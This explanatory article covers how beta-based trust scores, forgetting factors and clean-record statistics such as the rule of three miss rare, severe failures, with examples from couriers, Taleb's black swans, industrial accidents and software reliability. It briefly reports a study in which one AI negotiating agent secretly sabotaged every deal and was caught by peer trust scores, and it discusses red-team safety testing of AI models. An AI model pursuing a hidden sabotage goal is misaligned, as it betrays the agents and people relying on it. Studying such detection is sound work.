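# Black swan blindness in trust models: why scores built from past interactions miss rare, severe failures

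## How does a computer turn past interactions into a trust score?

A trust model is a rule for estimating how far one party, the trustor, can rely on another, the trustee, which may be a person, a company, a machine or a program. The model uses a record of past interactions with the trustee, including the outcome of each, to compute a trust score. Most researchers interpret this score as the probability that the next interaction will go well.

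Scores like this work reasonably well for common disappointments, such as sellers who ship late. They work much less well for rare, severe failures, because a record can run to thousands of interactions without containing one. "Black swan blindness" is a descriptive label for this weakness, not an established term in trust research. The weakness starts with how the score is calculated.

Trust models spread with online markets. Buyers on the early web dealt with strangers, often in another jurisdiction, and a lawsuit could cost more than the goods, so auction sites let buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. According to *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007), eBay subtracted the negative ratings from the positive ones, while Amazon took an average. On file-sharing networks, anyone could offer a virus under the name of a song, so researchers proposed scores to find the machines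 worth downloading from. In wireless sensor networks, where small radio devices pass each other's data along, trust scores help route data around devices that misbehave. *Systematic Design of Trust Management Systems for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2014) reviews such schemes.

The newest use of trust scores is choosing among AI agents, programs that use a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes reputation in a framework for deciding which agent should get a task. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, an agent's score determines how much its vote counts and which actions it may perform, so a wrong score gives power to the wrong agent.

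A reputation is a trust score that draws on many parties' reports, not only on the trustor's own experience. It can therefore differ from the trustor's personal trust in the trustee. Jøsang gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which someone who knows the trustee personally could reasonably say.

### The beta reputation system

Much of this work uses or adapts a calculation from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). Suppose that every interaction goes either well or badly, and that the trustee has some fixed probability p of making it go well. The trustor does not know p, only that r past interactions went well and s went badly.

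Before the first interaction, the trustor treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each outcome then shifts the weight. If the true success probability is p, the chance of seeing a particular sequence of r good and s bad outcomes is p^r × (1 − p)^s. Values of p that make the actual record likely gain weight, and values that make it unlikely lose weight. Rescaling the result so that the total weight equals 1 gives a curve over all possible values of p:

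f(p) = p^r (1 − p)^s / ∫₀¹ x^r (1 − x)^s dx

Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, with parameters α = r + 1 and β = s + 1. Its average is α / (α + β), and that average is the trust score:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail give the example of a record with seven good outcomes and one bad one, which scores 8/10, or 0.8. They call 0.8 the most likely value, but it is the average of the curve, which peaks at 7/8, or 0.875. The two values differ because the formula adds 1 to the number of good outcomes and 2 to the total, as if every record included one more good outcome and one more bad one. An unknown trustee therefore starts at 1/2, and one good outcome raises the score to 2/3. No finite record can raise it to 1, but a thousand good outcomes with no bad ones bring it to 0.999.

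Outcomes need not be all or nothing. A half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to each count.

Reports are combined by adding their counts. If one buyer has seen seven good outcomes and one bad, and another has seen thirteen good and two bad, the pooled record is twenty good and three bad, and the score is 21/25, or 0.84. The reports have to be independent, since counting the same report twice would overstate the evidence. Jøsang and Ismail also let the operator give less weight to reports from people with a poor reputation.

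Pooling also requires the trustee to behave the same way towards everyone and the reporters to tell the truth. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) set out these conditions in *TRAVOS*, a model for software agents that form temporary partnerships, but did not expect either to hold reliably. Their model compares each reporter's earlier opinions with what the trustor later saw, and gives less weight to reports from those who have been wrong. In simulations with lying reporters, its errors were never larger than those of the beta reputation system. When all twenty reporters lied, however, both models did worse than a trustor who gave every trustee a score of 0.5.

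### Letting old evidence fade

A seller can change owners and a machine can wear out, so old outcomes may say little about the present. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the model multiplies the old evidence at each new interaction:

new r = λ × old r + latest r

new s = λ × old s + latest s

The computer only has to store two numbers, however long the record is. Past outcomes keep their full weight when λ = 1, while only the last outcome counts when λ = 0.

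In one of their examples, a trustee produces 25 good outcomes and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the final score is 26/52, or 0.5, which is a poor description of someone who has just failed 25 times in a row. With λ = 0.9 the score is about 0.14. Forgetting also limits how much evidence the score can reflect. At λ = 0.9 the faded counts can never add up to more than 10, however many interactions take place, so the score can never rise above 11/12 or fall below 1/12. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, describe the choice of factor as a trade-off between accuracy and evidence, and propose a method that adjusts it automatically. Fading also makes old failures count for less, which matters a great deal if failures are rare.

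*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) traces a shift in trust modelling over the past decade towards machine learning, including neural networks that work on the links between users. But the old counting rule is coming back to some extent among AI agents. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), agents rate their peers with beta counts that start at (1, 1) and decay over time.

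Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested a version of the rule. Five AI agents negotiated a series of deals, and one of them had a hidden goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, each agent reported positive and negative observations about the others, such as a compromise that another party confirmed or an unexplained reversal. A beta formula with a forgetting factor then updated the scores. This method reliably identified the saboteur in every condition, but the agents did not reach significantly more agreements until they also received guidance on how to use the scores. The test favoured the beta rule because the saboteur had a reason to obstruct in every game, so evidence accumulated quickly.

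### How sure is the score?

A trustee with 4 good outcomes out of 5 and another with 800 out of 1,000 have both succeeded 80% of the time. The formula gives 5/7, or 0.71, for the short record and 801/1,002, or 0.80, for the long one. This small difference comes entirely from the two imaginary outcomes, and it doesn't convey how much more the trustor knows about the second trustee. Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, point out that 6 good and 2 bad outcomes give the same score, 0.70, as 69 good and 29 bad.

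The beta curve is broad for a short record of interactions and narrow for a long one. Later models therefore report a second number beside the score to show the curve's width, which researchers have measured in several ways.

Jøsang's subjective logic splits the trustor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. In the version that matches the beta formula, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). As outcomes accumulate, uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Belief plus half the uncertainty equals the ordinary trust score.

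Teacy and colleagues choose a margin of error, ε, and define confidence as the share of the area under the curve that lies within ε of the score. If confidence falls below a threshold, the trustor looks for other people's reports.

Wang and Singh start from the flat line that represents complete ignorance and measure how far the curve has moved away from it. Their certainty is the area of the curve that lies above the flat line:

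c(r, s) = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp

It equals 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as the curve narrows around one value. The measures for the two trustees are as follows.

| Measure | 4 good out of 5 | 800 good out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty in subjective logic | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| Confidence of Teacy and colleagues, with ε = 0.1 | 0.43 | above 0.999 |
| Certainty of Wang and Singh | 0.409 | 0.925 |

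The measures give the same ranking but depend on different features of the evidence. Uncertainty in subjective logic depends only on the number of outcomes. Wang and Singh object that mixed evidence should leave a trustor less sure than unanimous evidence. Their certainty measure is 0.54 for four good outcomes out of four, but 0.29 for two good and two bad.

They also tested their model on real ratings of five Amazon sellers, using each seller's earlier ratings to predict the next one. For all five, its average error was lower than that of Amazon's plain average (0.388 against 0.473 for one seller). They concede that marketplace ratings lean positive, partly because only sellers with high ratings survive long enough to collect many. Average error is a fair test of how well a model predicts ordinary sales, but it would hardly change if one sale in ten thousand ended in disaster.

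The same caution applies to the confidence figures. A confidence above 0.999 for the long record means that p almost certainly lies within 0.1 of the score, provided that p is a single, steady value. That margin is also wide enough to include both 0.999 and 0.95, although a trustee with a success probability of 0.95 fails fifty times as often as one with 0.999.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

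The formula treats interactions as repeated tosses of one biased coin. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) describes transactions as independent trials, each with the same success probability p. Independence rules out, for instance, a single faulty update that spoils a hundred interactions at once, and a trustee that changes would violate the assumption of a constant p. Teacy and colleagues also assume a constant p, but call this "an unsafe assumption" in their conclusion. A forgetting factor helps the score catch up after a change but can't predict one, and a trustee may even behave well on purpose until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

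The interactions also have to be of the same kind. Jøsang gives every trust relationship a scope, which is the purpose for which it holds. Alice may trust Bob to look after her child without trusting him to fix her car. Teacy and colleagues assume that the obligations in a record are similar, and recommend separate assessments for different ones. Separate assessments are manageable for a seller of used books but much harder for AI agents, which take on open-ended work. For example, an agent can earn an excellent score by summarising documents and then receive permission to delete them. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for AI agents that debate a question before answering it, describes the agents' reliability as highly dependent on the task.

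The plain formula also ignores how severe a failure is. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) identifies the two-way outcome, success or failure, as the basic assumption of beta models. Every failure adds one to s, so a record of 999 good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.998 whether the bad one was a late parcel or a house fire. Jøsang and Ismail partly address this by letting the operator give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions. But price is a poor measure of harm, since a cheap phone charger can burn down a house, and weighting cannot account for a failure that has not happened yet.

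Jøsang makes a related distinction between reliability trust, the estimate that someone or something will perform, and decision trust, the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. For example, a person who refuses to climb down an old, worn rope in a fire drill may sensibly use it in a real fire. The rope is equally reliable both times, but the consequences of using or refusing it have changed. A trust score measures reliability trust. In 2007, Jøsang found only a few computational models that explicitly took risk into account.

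The last assumption is that future interactions will resemble past ones. The counts all come from past conditions, so a larger r makes the curve narrower without making it any more relevant to new conditions. Wang and Singh acknowledge this. They cite the writer Nassim Taleb on unanticipated situations and write that when circumstances change drastically in unforeseen ways, "all bets are off", even for the most trustworthy party. They promise better record-keeping, but do not claim that a computer would cope with such situations any better than people do.

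## What is a black swan, and which kinds does a trust score miss?

Europeans were once sure that all swans were white, because they had only seen white ones. Then travellers found black swans in Australia. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a trader turned essayist, used the black swan as a symbol for a class of surprises in short pieces such as *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (2004) and in his book *The Black Swan* (2007).

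The book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, gives three criteria for a black swan. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". Its impact is extreme, and afterwards people explain it as if they could have seen it coming. Taleb includes good surprises, such as scientific discoveries, but only the harmful ones are a problem for someone relying on a trust score.

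### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known illustration, the turkey in the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, adapts an example by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. People feed the turkey daily for a thousand days. Each meal makes it more confident that they care about its welfare, so it feels safest just before Thanksgiving, when they kill it.

A turkey that used a beta reputation system would not foresee its slaughter either. After a thousand good days, its trust score for the butcher would be 0.999. Forgetting old evidence would not help, because with a forgetting factor of 0.9 the score would stay at about 0.92 for most of the turkey's life, including the last morning. Adding the final day to the full record would lower the score only to 0.998.

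The same day does not surprise the butcher, who knows it is coming. Taleb concludes that a black swan exists only relative to what somebody expects, and he warns readers against looking for an "objective" one. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. New knowledge can therefore remove a black swan. Taleb's example of how false confidence can create one is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose mathematical methods, backed by two Nobel-winning economists, reassured the financial world until the fund collapsed in 1998. A trust score of 0.999 can have the same effect if the trustor stops looking for other evidence.

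The phrase "Black Swan blindness" is also Taleb's. It heads a short passage in the sixth chapter of his book, where he asks why people who supposedly neglect rare events still buy lottery tickets and worry about terrorism. He answers that people overestimate the rare events they hear about on television and underestimate the ones nobody discusses. He cites experiments in which people gave too little weight to a rare outcome when they had to learn its frequency from experience. Taleb was writing about human minds, whereas a formula misses rare events because of which outcomes enter the record and how it counts them.

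### Four ways to miss a severe failure

Suppose a courier firm has made 1,000 deliveries without a complaint, which gives it a trust score of 0.999. A disaster could still happen, and the score could miss it in several ways.

The simplest kind of black swan is a disaster that has a small, fixed probability and has not happened yet. Suppose a fault in a delivery firm's electric vans burns down a customer's house once in every 100,000 deliveries, on average. A firm with this fault has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without a fire. A firm without it has a 100% chance, so a clean record barely helps to distinguish them. In principle, this is the easiest kind of blindness to cure, because the probability of failure stays constant and a long enough record would eventually include a fire, but that record may have to be very long.

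A disaster can also be in the record already but count no more than a trivial failure. Suppose one firm delivers ten parcels in 1,000 late, costing customers $5 each time, while another delivers 999 parcels perfectly and burns down a $300,000 house with the other one. The second firm scores higher, 0.998 against 0.989, although its deliveries have done an average of $300 of damage each, compared with five cents for the first firm's. One fire is weak evidence of how often the firm causes fires, but a trustor would surely want to know about it.

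Jøsang later extended the beta system to graded outcomes. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) explains that this Dirichlet reputation system accepts ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of only complete success or failure. The scale helps with mediocre service but much less with catastrophes, because a customer can give a lost parcel a 1, and the owner of the burnt house can't give anything lower. A count of good and bad outcomes can also hide the size of a loss. Taleb writes that in the summer of 1982, large American banks lost nearly everything they had ever earned when borrowers across South and Central America defaulted together, yet a tally of the banks' good and bad years would still have looked excellent.

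A trust score can also miss failures that arise under new conditions. If the courier made all 1,000 deliveries in summer, the record contains no evidence about driving on ice, where the failure probability may be quite different. Another thousand summer deliveries would raise the score from 0.999 to 0.9995 without giving the trustor any evidence about winter driving.

Finally, the trustee may fail on purpose. The courier's owner might deliver low-value parcels reliably for years and steal the first one that contains diamonds. The turkey belongs in this group because the feeding was part of the plan to kill it. The good outcomes in such a record are real, but they reflect what the trustee gained from behaving well at the time. They are weak evidence of what the trustee will do when it can gain more from betrayal.

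A dishonest trustee can also keep failures out of the record. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a sender who sometimes reports a low value when the true value is high. An honest low report moves the sender's reputation towards 1, and a detected lie moves it towards 0. An undetected lie leaves it unchanged, so the score overstates the sender's honesty whenever some lies go undetected. For example, if half of the low reports are lies and the receiver catches one lie in five, the score settles around 0.83 rather than 0.5.

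These cases can overlap, and a trustor looking at a score of 0.999 usually cannot tell which of them applies, if any. But they need different remedies. More observations help with a rare but steady fault, and better record-keeping helps with lost severity, but neither helps much with winter or a thief.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that black swans also arise in unchanging environments, because people misjudge how bad an event is and how likely it is. They argue that machine-learning researchers have relied too much on the assumption that black swans occur only in changing environments and that all the dangers of a stable one will eventually appear.

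They define such events within a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is negative if the agent loses something. An event is a combination of a state and an action. It has a true reward R and a true probability P, meaning the share of the time that it occurs. The agent, however, sees a distorted reward, u(R), and a distorted probability. A black swan is an event that meets two conditions:

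High risk: R − u(R) < −C

Rarity: 0 < P < ε, while the perceived probability is 0

C is a large number and ε a small one. The event is far worse than the agent thinks, and it happens occasionally although the agent considers it impossible. Strictly, the distortion applies to cumulative probabilities, and the perceived probability of an event is zero where the distorting function is flat. With C = 500 and ε = 0.001, a loss of 1,000 that the agent mistakes for a loss of 50 meets the first condition, since −1,000 + 50 = −950, which is below −500. It also meets the second if it happens once in 10,000 steps and the agent considers it impossible.

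The distortions come from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Lee and colleagues introduce the theory with an example of people being too cautious, although a black swan requires them to be not cautious enough. In the example, the theory predicts that most people facing a 1% chance of losing 1,000 will pay a premium of 15 for insurance, even though the expected loss is only 10. Their main historical case is also debatable. They argue that only investors' perceptions changed in the three days before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. But losing lenders changes a bank's actual position, so the environment was hardly constant.

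The mathematical result is more useful. As the agent gathers experience, its estimates converge on the values of the world as the agent perceives it. The gap between those values and the true ones has a lower limit that more experience doesn't reduce. But the limit in the paper's formula is above zero only if the misjudged losses span more than half the range of possible losses, so the theorem concerns only badly distorted perception.

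Trust scores fit the first condition better than the second. Counting a house fire as one more failure is a distortion of value, and collecting more outcomes will not correct it. But the beta formula never gives failure a probability of zero. After 1,000 clean deliveries, it still estimates about one failure per thousand, far more often than the faulty vans catch fire. The formula has no separate probability for fires, and a trustor who reads "one failure in a thousand" will probably think of late parcels.

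Under a later definition, from *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025), an event is a black swan when a policy that looks close to optimal in the agent's model of the world has a very different value in reality. The source of the mistake does not matter, so this definition would cover the courier's winter accident and the theft as well as the fire.

### Do people worry too much about black swans?

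Rare disasters can also make people too fearful. Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, argue that the impact of a shocking event comes mostly from the reaction to it. They compare September 11 with the 1985 destruction of an Air India airliner that had left Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as large as the American one, but Canada responded by tightening airport security and opening a police investigation, while the United States went to war.

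People then tend to mistake an aberration for the first of many similar events. After September 11, nearly all American intelligence officials expected a second, worse wave of attacks. As of 2016, scarcely any other terrorist attack, before or since, had done even a tenth as much damage. Mueller and Stewart, writing that year, put an American's yearly risk of being killed by a terrorist at about one in four million, with September 11 included. Yet around 40% of Americans still told pollsters that they worried about terrorists harming them or their families, about the same share as at the end of 2001. A customer makes the same sort of error by leaving a good courier after one freak accident and switching to a firm with worse drivers.

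This is a good argument against panic, but it doesn't answer the objection to trust scores. Taleb writes that people expect a black swan to recur once it has happened, even when the odds have fallen. Because people neglect the event before it happens and overreact afterwards, evidence of overreaction is not evidence against neglect. The point about reactions also has limited force here, because a trust model can measure direct harm, such as the loss of the customer's house, which doesn't depend on how the neighbours react.

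The complaints about Taleb's definition are harder to answer. Mueller and Stewart accuse him of selection bias because he counts only surprises that had extreme effects, so his examples cannot show that surprises generally have them. They add that historians find explanations for practically every event, so his third criterion, that the event looks predictable afterwards, excludes almost nothing. Vermeulen, in *The black swan paradox* (2025), goes further and calls this criterion circular. Taleb said Covid-19 was not a black swan because it was "wholly predictable", but looking predictable afterwards is part of his own definition. Vermeulen would replace the yes-or-no category with a continuum of perceived predictability and impact, with "grey swans" in the middle.

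A definition for trust scores can drop the third criterion, because it describes what people do after a disaster, when the score has already failed. For a trustor, a black swan is then an event that is rare, severe and unexpected given the evidence the observer had. What counts as rare or severe is a matter of judgement, as Vermeulen says, and will differ between a bookseller and a chemical plant.

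### Is "black swan" just an excuse?

Safety engineers object, more practically, that the label excuses careless managers. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, writes that both government and industry have used these metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. A Stanford release about her work, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), gives the AIDS virus as one of very few true black swans. In her view, the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant do not qualify, because earthquakes in 869 and 1611 had sent similar waves towards the same coast and the plant's designers ignored them.

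Krausmann and Necci (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, make the same case about industrial accidents that natural hazards set off. When Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in Texas in 2017, the plant lost the cooling for its organic peroxides, which caught fire. The company called it an act of God, but its insurer had warned it about the flood risk. Krausmann and Necci also cite two reviews of accidents in the process industries, one covering 68 accidents and the other 50. Neither reviewer found an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

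Those reviews deserve some caution because the reviewers knew the outcomes, and hindsight makes most warnings look clearer than they were. Vermeulen suggests testing whether someone made a usable prediction before the event. The insurer's warning passes that test. The old tsunami records come close, since the designers could have consulted them even if nobody had turned them into a forecast.

Part of the dispute is over what "black swan" means. Krausmann and Necci describe three meanings that the risk researchers Aven and Krohn distinguish: an event unknown to science, an event unknown to a particular person though others know about it, and a known event that somebody judged too unlikely to matter. Krausmann and Necci accept only the first, because the other two can be used to excuse bad management. By that standard, most of the failures that trust scores miss are not black swans, because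 engineers already know about hazards such as battery fires and icy roads.

But a trust score uses much less information than science does, only the outcomes of past interactions, so the definition that fits best is an event that surprises an observer who lacks what others know. Calling an event a black swan in this sense doesn't excuse anyone for missing it. A score computed from Fukushima's operating history would have included no tsunami, but the plant's owner was free to look at older records. Paté-Cornell recommends watching for precursors and near-misses and using all the available information, because the statistics may come from too small a sample or from a system that has since changed.

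## What does a clean record prove about rare, severe failures?

Whether a record is too small depends on how rare the failure is. Let q be the probability that an interaction fails, so that q = 1 − p in the notation of the beta formula. Assume for now that q is constant and that the interactions are independent. One interaction goes well with probability 1 − q, two in a row with probability (1 − q)², and n in a row with probability

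P(clean record) = (1 − q)^n

A trustee that fails once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. If it does, its trust score is 1,001/1,002, or 0.999, the same score a trustee that never fails would get.

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean interactions | Chance of 10,000 | Chance of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
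| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Trust score after a clean record | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

The score in the bottom row depends only on the length of the record. A trustee that fails once in 10,000 interactions and one that fails once in ten million can both score 0.999, though the difference matters to the trustor if the failure is a house fire.

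A clean record is still good evidence against common failures. A trustee that fails once in 100 interactions has almost no chance of producing 1,000 clean ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends safety tests of AI models on these grounds. Evaluators send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and count how often it gives one. A few hundred clean results are good evidence against harms that would occur about once in 100 prompts.

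For rare harms, clean results are much weaker evidence than a single failure. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts or only half as often. AdvBench, a popular test set, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's formulas, 520 clean results would lower the odds that the higher rate is the true one by about 0.3%, while one harmful answer among the 520 would nearly double those odds.

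Such small rates matter because popular systems handle many requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying a model's failure probability by the expected number of queries. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries will usually pass a test of 1,000, but will then fail about 100 times in its first million queries.

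### The rule of three

A trustor normally has to work backwards, from a clean record of n interactions to the highest failure rate that is still plausible. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

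q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean deliveries, a courier's customers can be 95% confident that it starts fires on fewer than 3 deliveries in 1,000. The faulty vans described earlier burn down a house once in 100,000 deliveries, which is 1/300 of that limit. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean deliveries (299,572, by Kaur's more exact calculation), or more than eight years for a courier that makes 100 deliveries a day.

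Here, "95% confident" means that if the true rate were above the ceiling, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the ceiling also depends on what the trustor believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%. The ceiling is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon with 50 uneventful operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 6%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. The paper also warns that the rule can make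 an unobserved side effect look more common than it is when people read the upper limit as an estimate.

The rule also assumes that the interactions are independent, which they often aren't. Test writers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If a courier's 1,000 deliveries were as closely related, perhaps because the same few vans made them all, they would count as about 290 independent deliveries, and the ceiling would rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation.

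The ceiling applies only to the conditions in which the record was made. Kaur proves that a clean result sets no limit on failures under other conditions, because the failures could all occur in situations that the tests hardly covered but users constantly encounter.

### When some failures cost more than others

Rare failures would matter less if they cost little. Suppose one online storage service drops the connection on one job in 100, which costs the customer $1 in wasted time. A second service never drops a connection but destroys the customer's archive on one job in 10,000, which costs $100,000. Over a long record, the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.9999.

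The expected loss per job is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. For the first service it is 1/100 × $1, or one cent. For the second, which has the better score, it is 1/10,000 × $100,000, or $10, a thousand times as much.

Recording the cost of each failure helps less than one might expect. After 1,000 jobs, there is a 90% chance that the second service has not yet destroyed anything, so its average recorded loss is zero and it still looks like the better choice. If it has destroyed one archive, the average is $100 per job, ten times the true figure, so no record of 1,000 jobs can give the correct average.

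To match the first service's expected loss of one cent, the second service would have to destroy an archive no more than once in 10 million jobs. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take 30 million clean jobs.

Even a correct average doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are. Over 10,000 jobs, a customer of the second service has a 63% chance of losing at least one archive, and one such loss could bankrupt a customer even though the average is $10. Tail measures describe the worst outcomes separately. Value at risk is the loss that a chosen share of outcomes does not exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss among the remaining, worst outcomes.

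| Measure | Drops connections | Destroys archives |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trust score | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Expected loss per job | $0.01 | $10 |
| Value at risk, 99.9% of jobs | $1 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of jobs | $1 | $10,000 |

Value at risk has the same flaw as the trust score. The second service destroys archives on only 0.01% of jobs, so its value at risk at the 99.9% level, the loss that 99.9% of jobs don't exceed, is zero. Expected shortfall ranks the services correctly because it averages the losses over the worst 0.1% of jobs, however large those losses are. But these figures are calculated from known probabilities and costs. A trustor who had only the service's clean record would calculate an expected shortfall of zero.

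*Analysing the Relationship Between Risk and Trust* (Jøsang and Lo Presti, 2004) proposed a model of decision trust based on how people decide when they have information about the risk. To use such a model, someone still has to supply the probability that an archive will be destroyed and how large the loss would be, and a clean record contains neither.

A trustor also needs to be surer when a failure would do more damage. Kaur divides the loss from releasing an unsafe AI model by the loss from delaying a safe one. If this ratio is 100, an evaluator who starts with even odds should release the model only if the tests shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 100 takes 915 clean tests, and distinguishing 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes 92,097. Raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 would only double these figures, because they grow with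 its logarithm. Rarity therefore increases the number of tests much more than severity does, as long as the rates being tested stay the same. In practice, greater severity usually lowers those rates too, because people tolerate severe failures less often.

### What forgetting costs

All these figures assume that every outcome keeps its full weight. A model with a forgetting factor discards some of that evidence. With λ = 0.99, the faded counts never add up to more than 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100 interactions' worth of evidence. After a million clean deliveries, a courier's score is 101/102, or 0.990, and the beta curve still allows a failure rate of up to about 2.9% at the 95% level. Further clean deliveries will not lower that figure. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) notes that with this kind of forgetting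 "strong certainty can be impossible".

Forgetting also reduces the weight of past failures. If the courier then burns down a house, its score drops from 0.990 to 0.980. After another 300 clean deliveries, or three days at a hundred deliveries a day, the fire has a weight of 0.99^300, about 5% of one failure, and the score is back within a thousandth of its value before the fire.

The argument for forgetting is that trustees change. ElSalamouny and colleagues work out when forgetting helps. They represent the trustee as a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between internal states the trustor can't observe, each with its own probability of success. They define error as the average squared difference between the estimated and the true probability that the next interaction goes well, and derive a formula for the error of a beta score with forgetting.

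In the main example, the trustee has four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. At each step it either stays in its state or moves to one of the other three, each equally likely. When it moves more often than it stays, forgetting almost nothing works best, because recent outcomes do little to predict the next one and the trustee's long-run average is a better guide. When the trustee usually stays put, an intermediate forgetting factor can do better, because a low factor leaves too few outcomes to estimate the current state and a high one mixes in outcomes from earlier states.

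When a trustee is very stable, the error is extremely sensitive to the choice of forgetting factor. As stability and the factor both approach 1, the error has no single limit because it depends on which approaches 1 faster. If the trustee never changes, the original beta formula without forgetting is best. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly infrequent, and that choosing the right factor is critical even then.

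Choosing the factor requires knowing how often the trustee changes, and a trustee that has changed once in ten years, or never, provides little evidence of that. Squared error is also a poor guide when failures are rare. Mistaking a success probability of 0.99 for 0.9999 adds only about 0.0001 to the error, while mistaking 0.5 for 0.7 adds 0.04, so a factor chosen to minimise the average error will mostly suit common failures. A designer could exempt severe failures from fading, but the old fire would then count against a courier indefinitely, even one that has replaced all the faulty vans.

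### A billion hours without a disaster

Software engineers ran into these limits long before anyone built trust scores for AI agents. Aviation rules required fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of an airliner's operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not an absurd demand, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year working life, and an airliner has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which they considered unreasonable. They asked whether anyone could show that a complex program met the same requirement.

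Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from tests of a command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. For various points in the testing, they used a statistical model to estimate the average time until the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
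| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happened because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the programmers fix those first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

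Suppose instead that testing has gone perfectly. If the program fails at a constant rate h per hour, it has a probability of e^(−h × t₀) of running for t₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini start by treating every value of h as equally likely, much as the beta formula does with p. Weighting each value by how well it explains the clean hours, and averaging over the result, gives the chance of another t clean hours:

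P(another t clean hours) = ∫₀^∞ t₀ e^(−h × t₀) e^(−h × t) dh = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the program had even odds of running another billion without failing.

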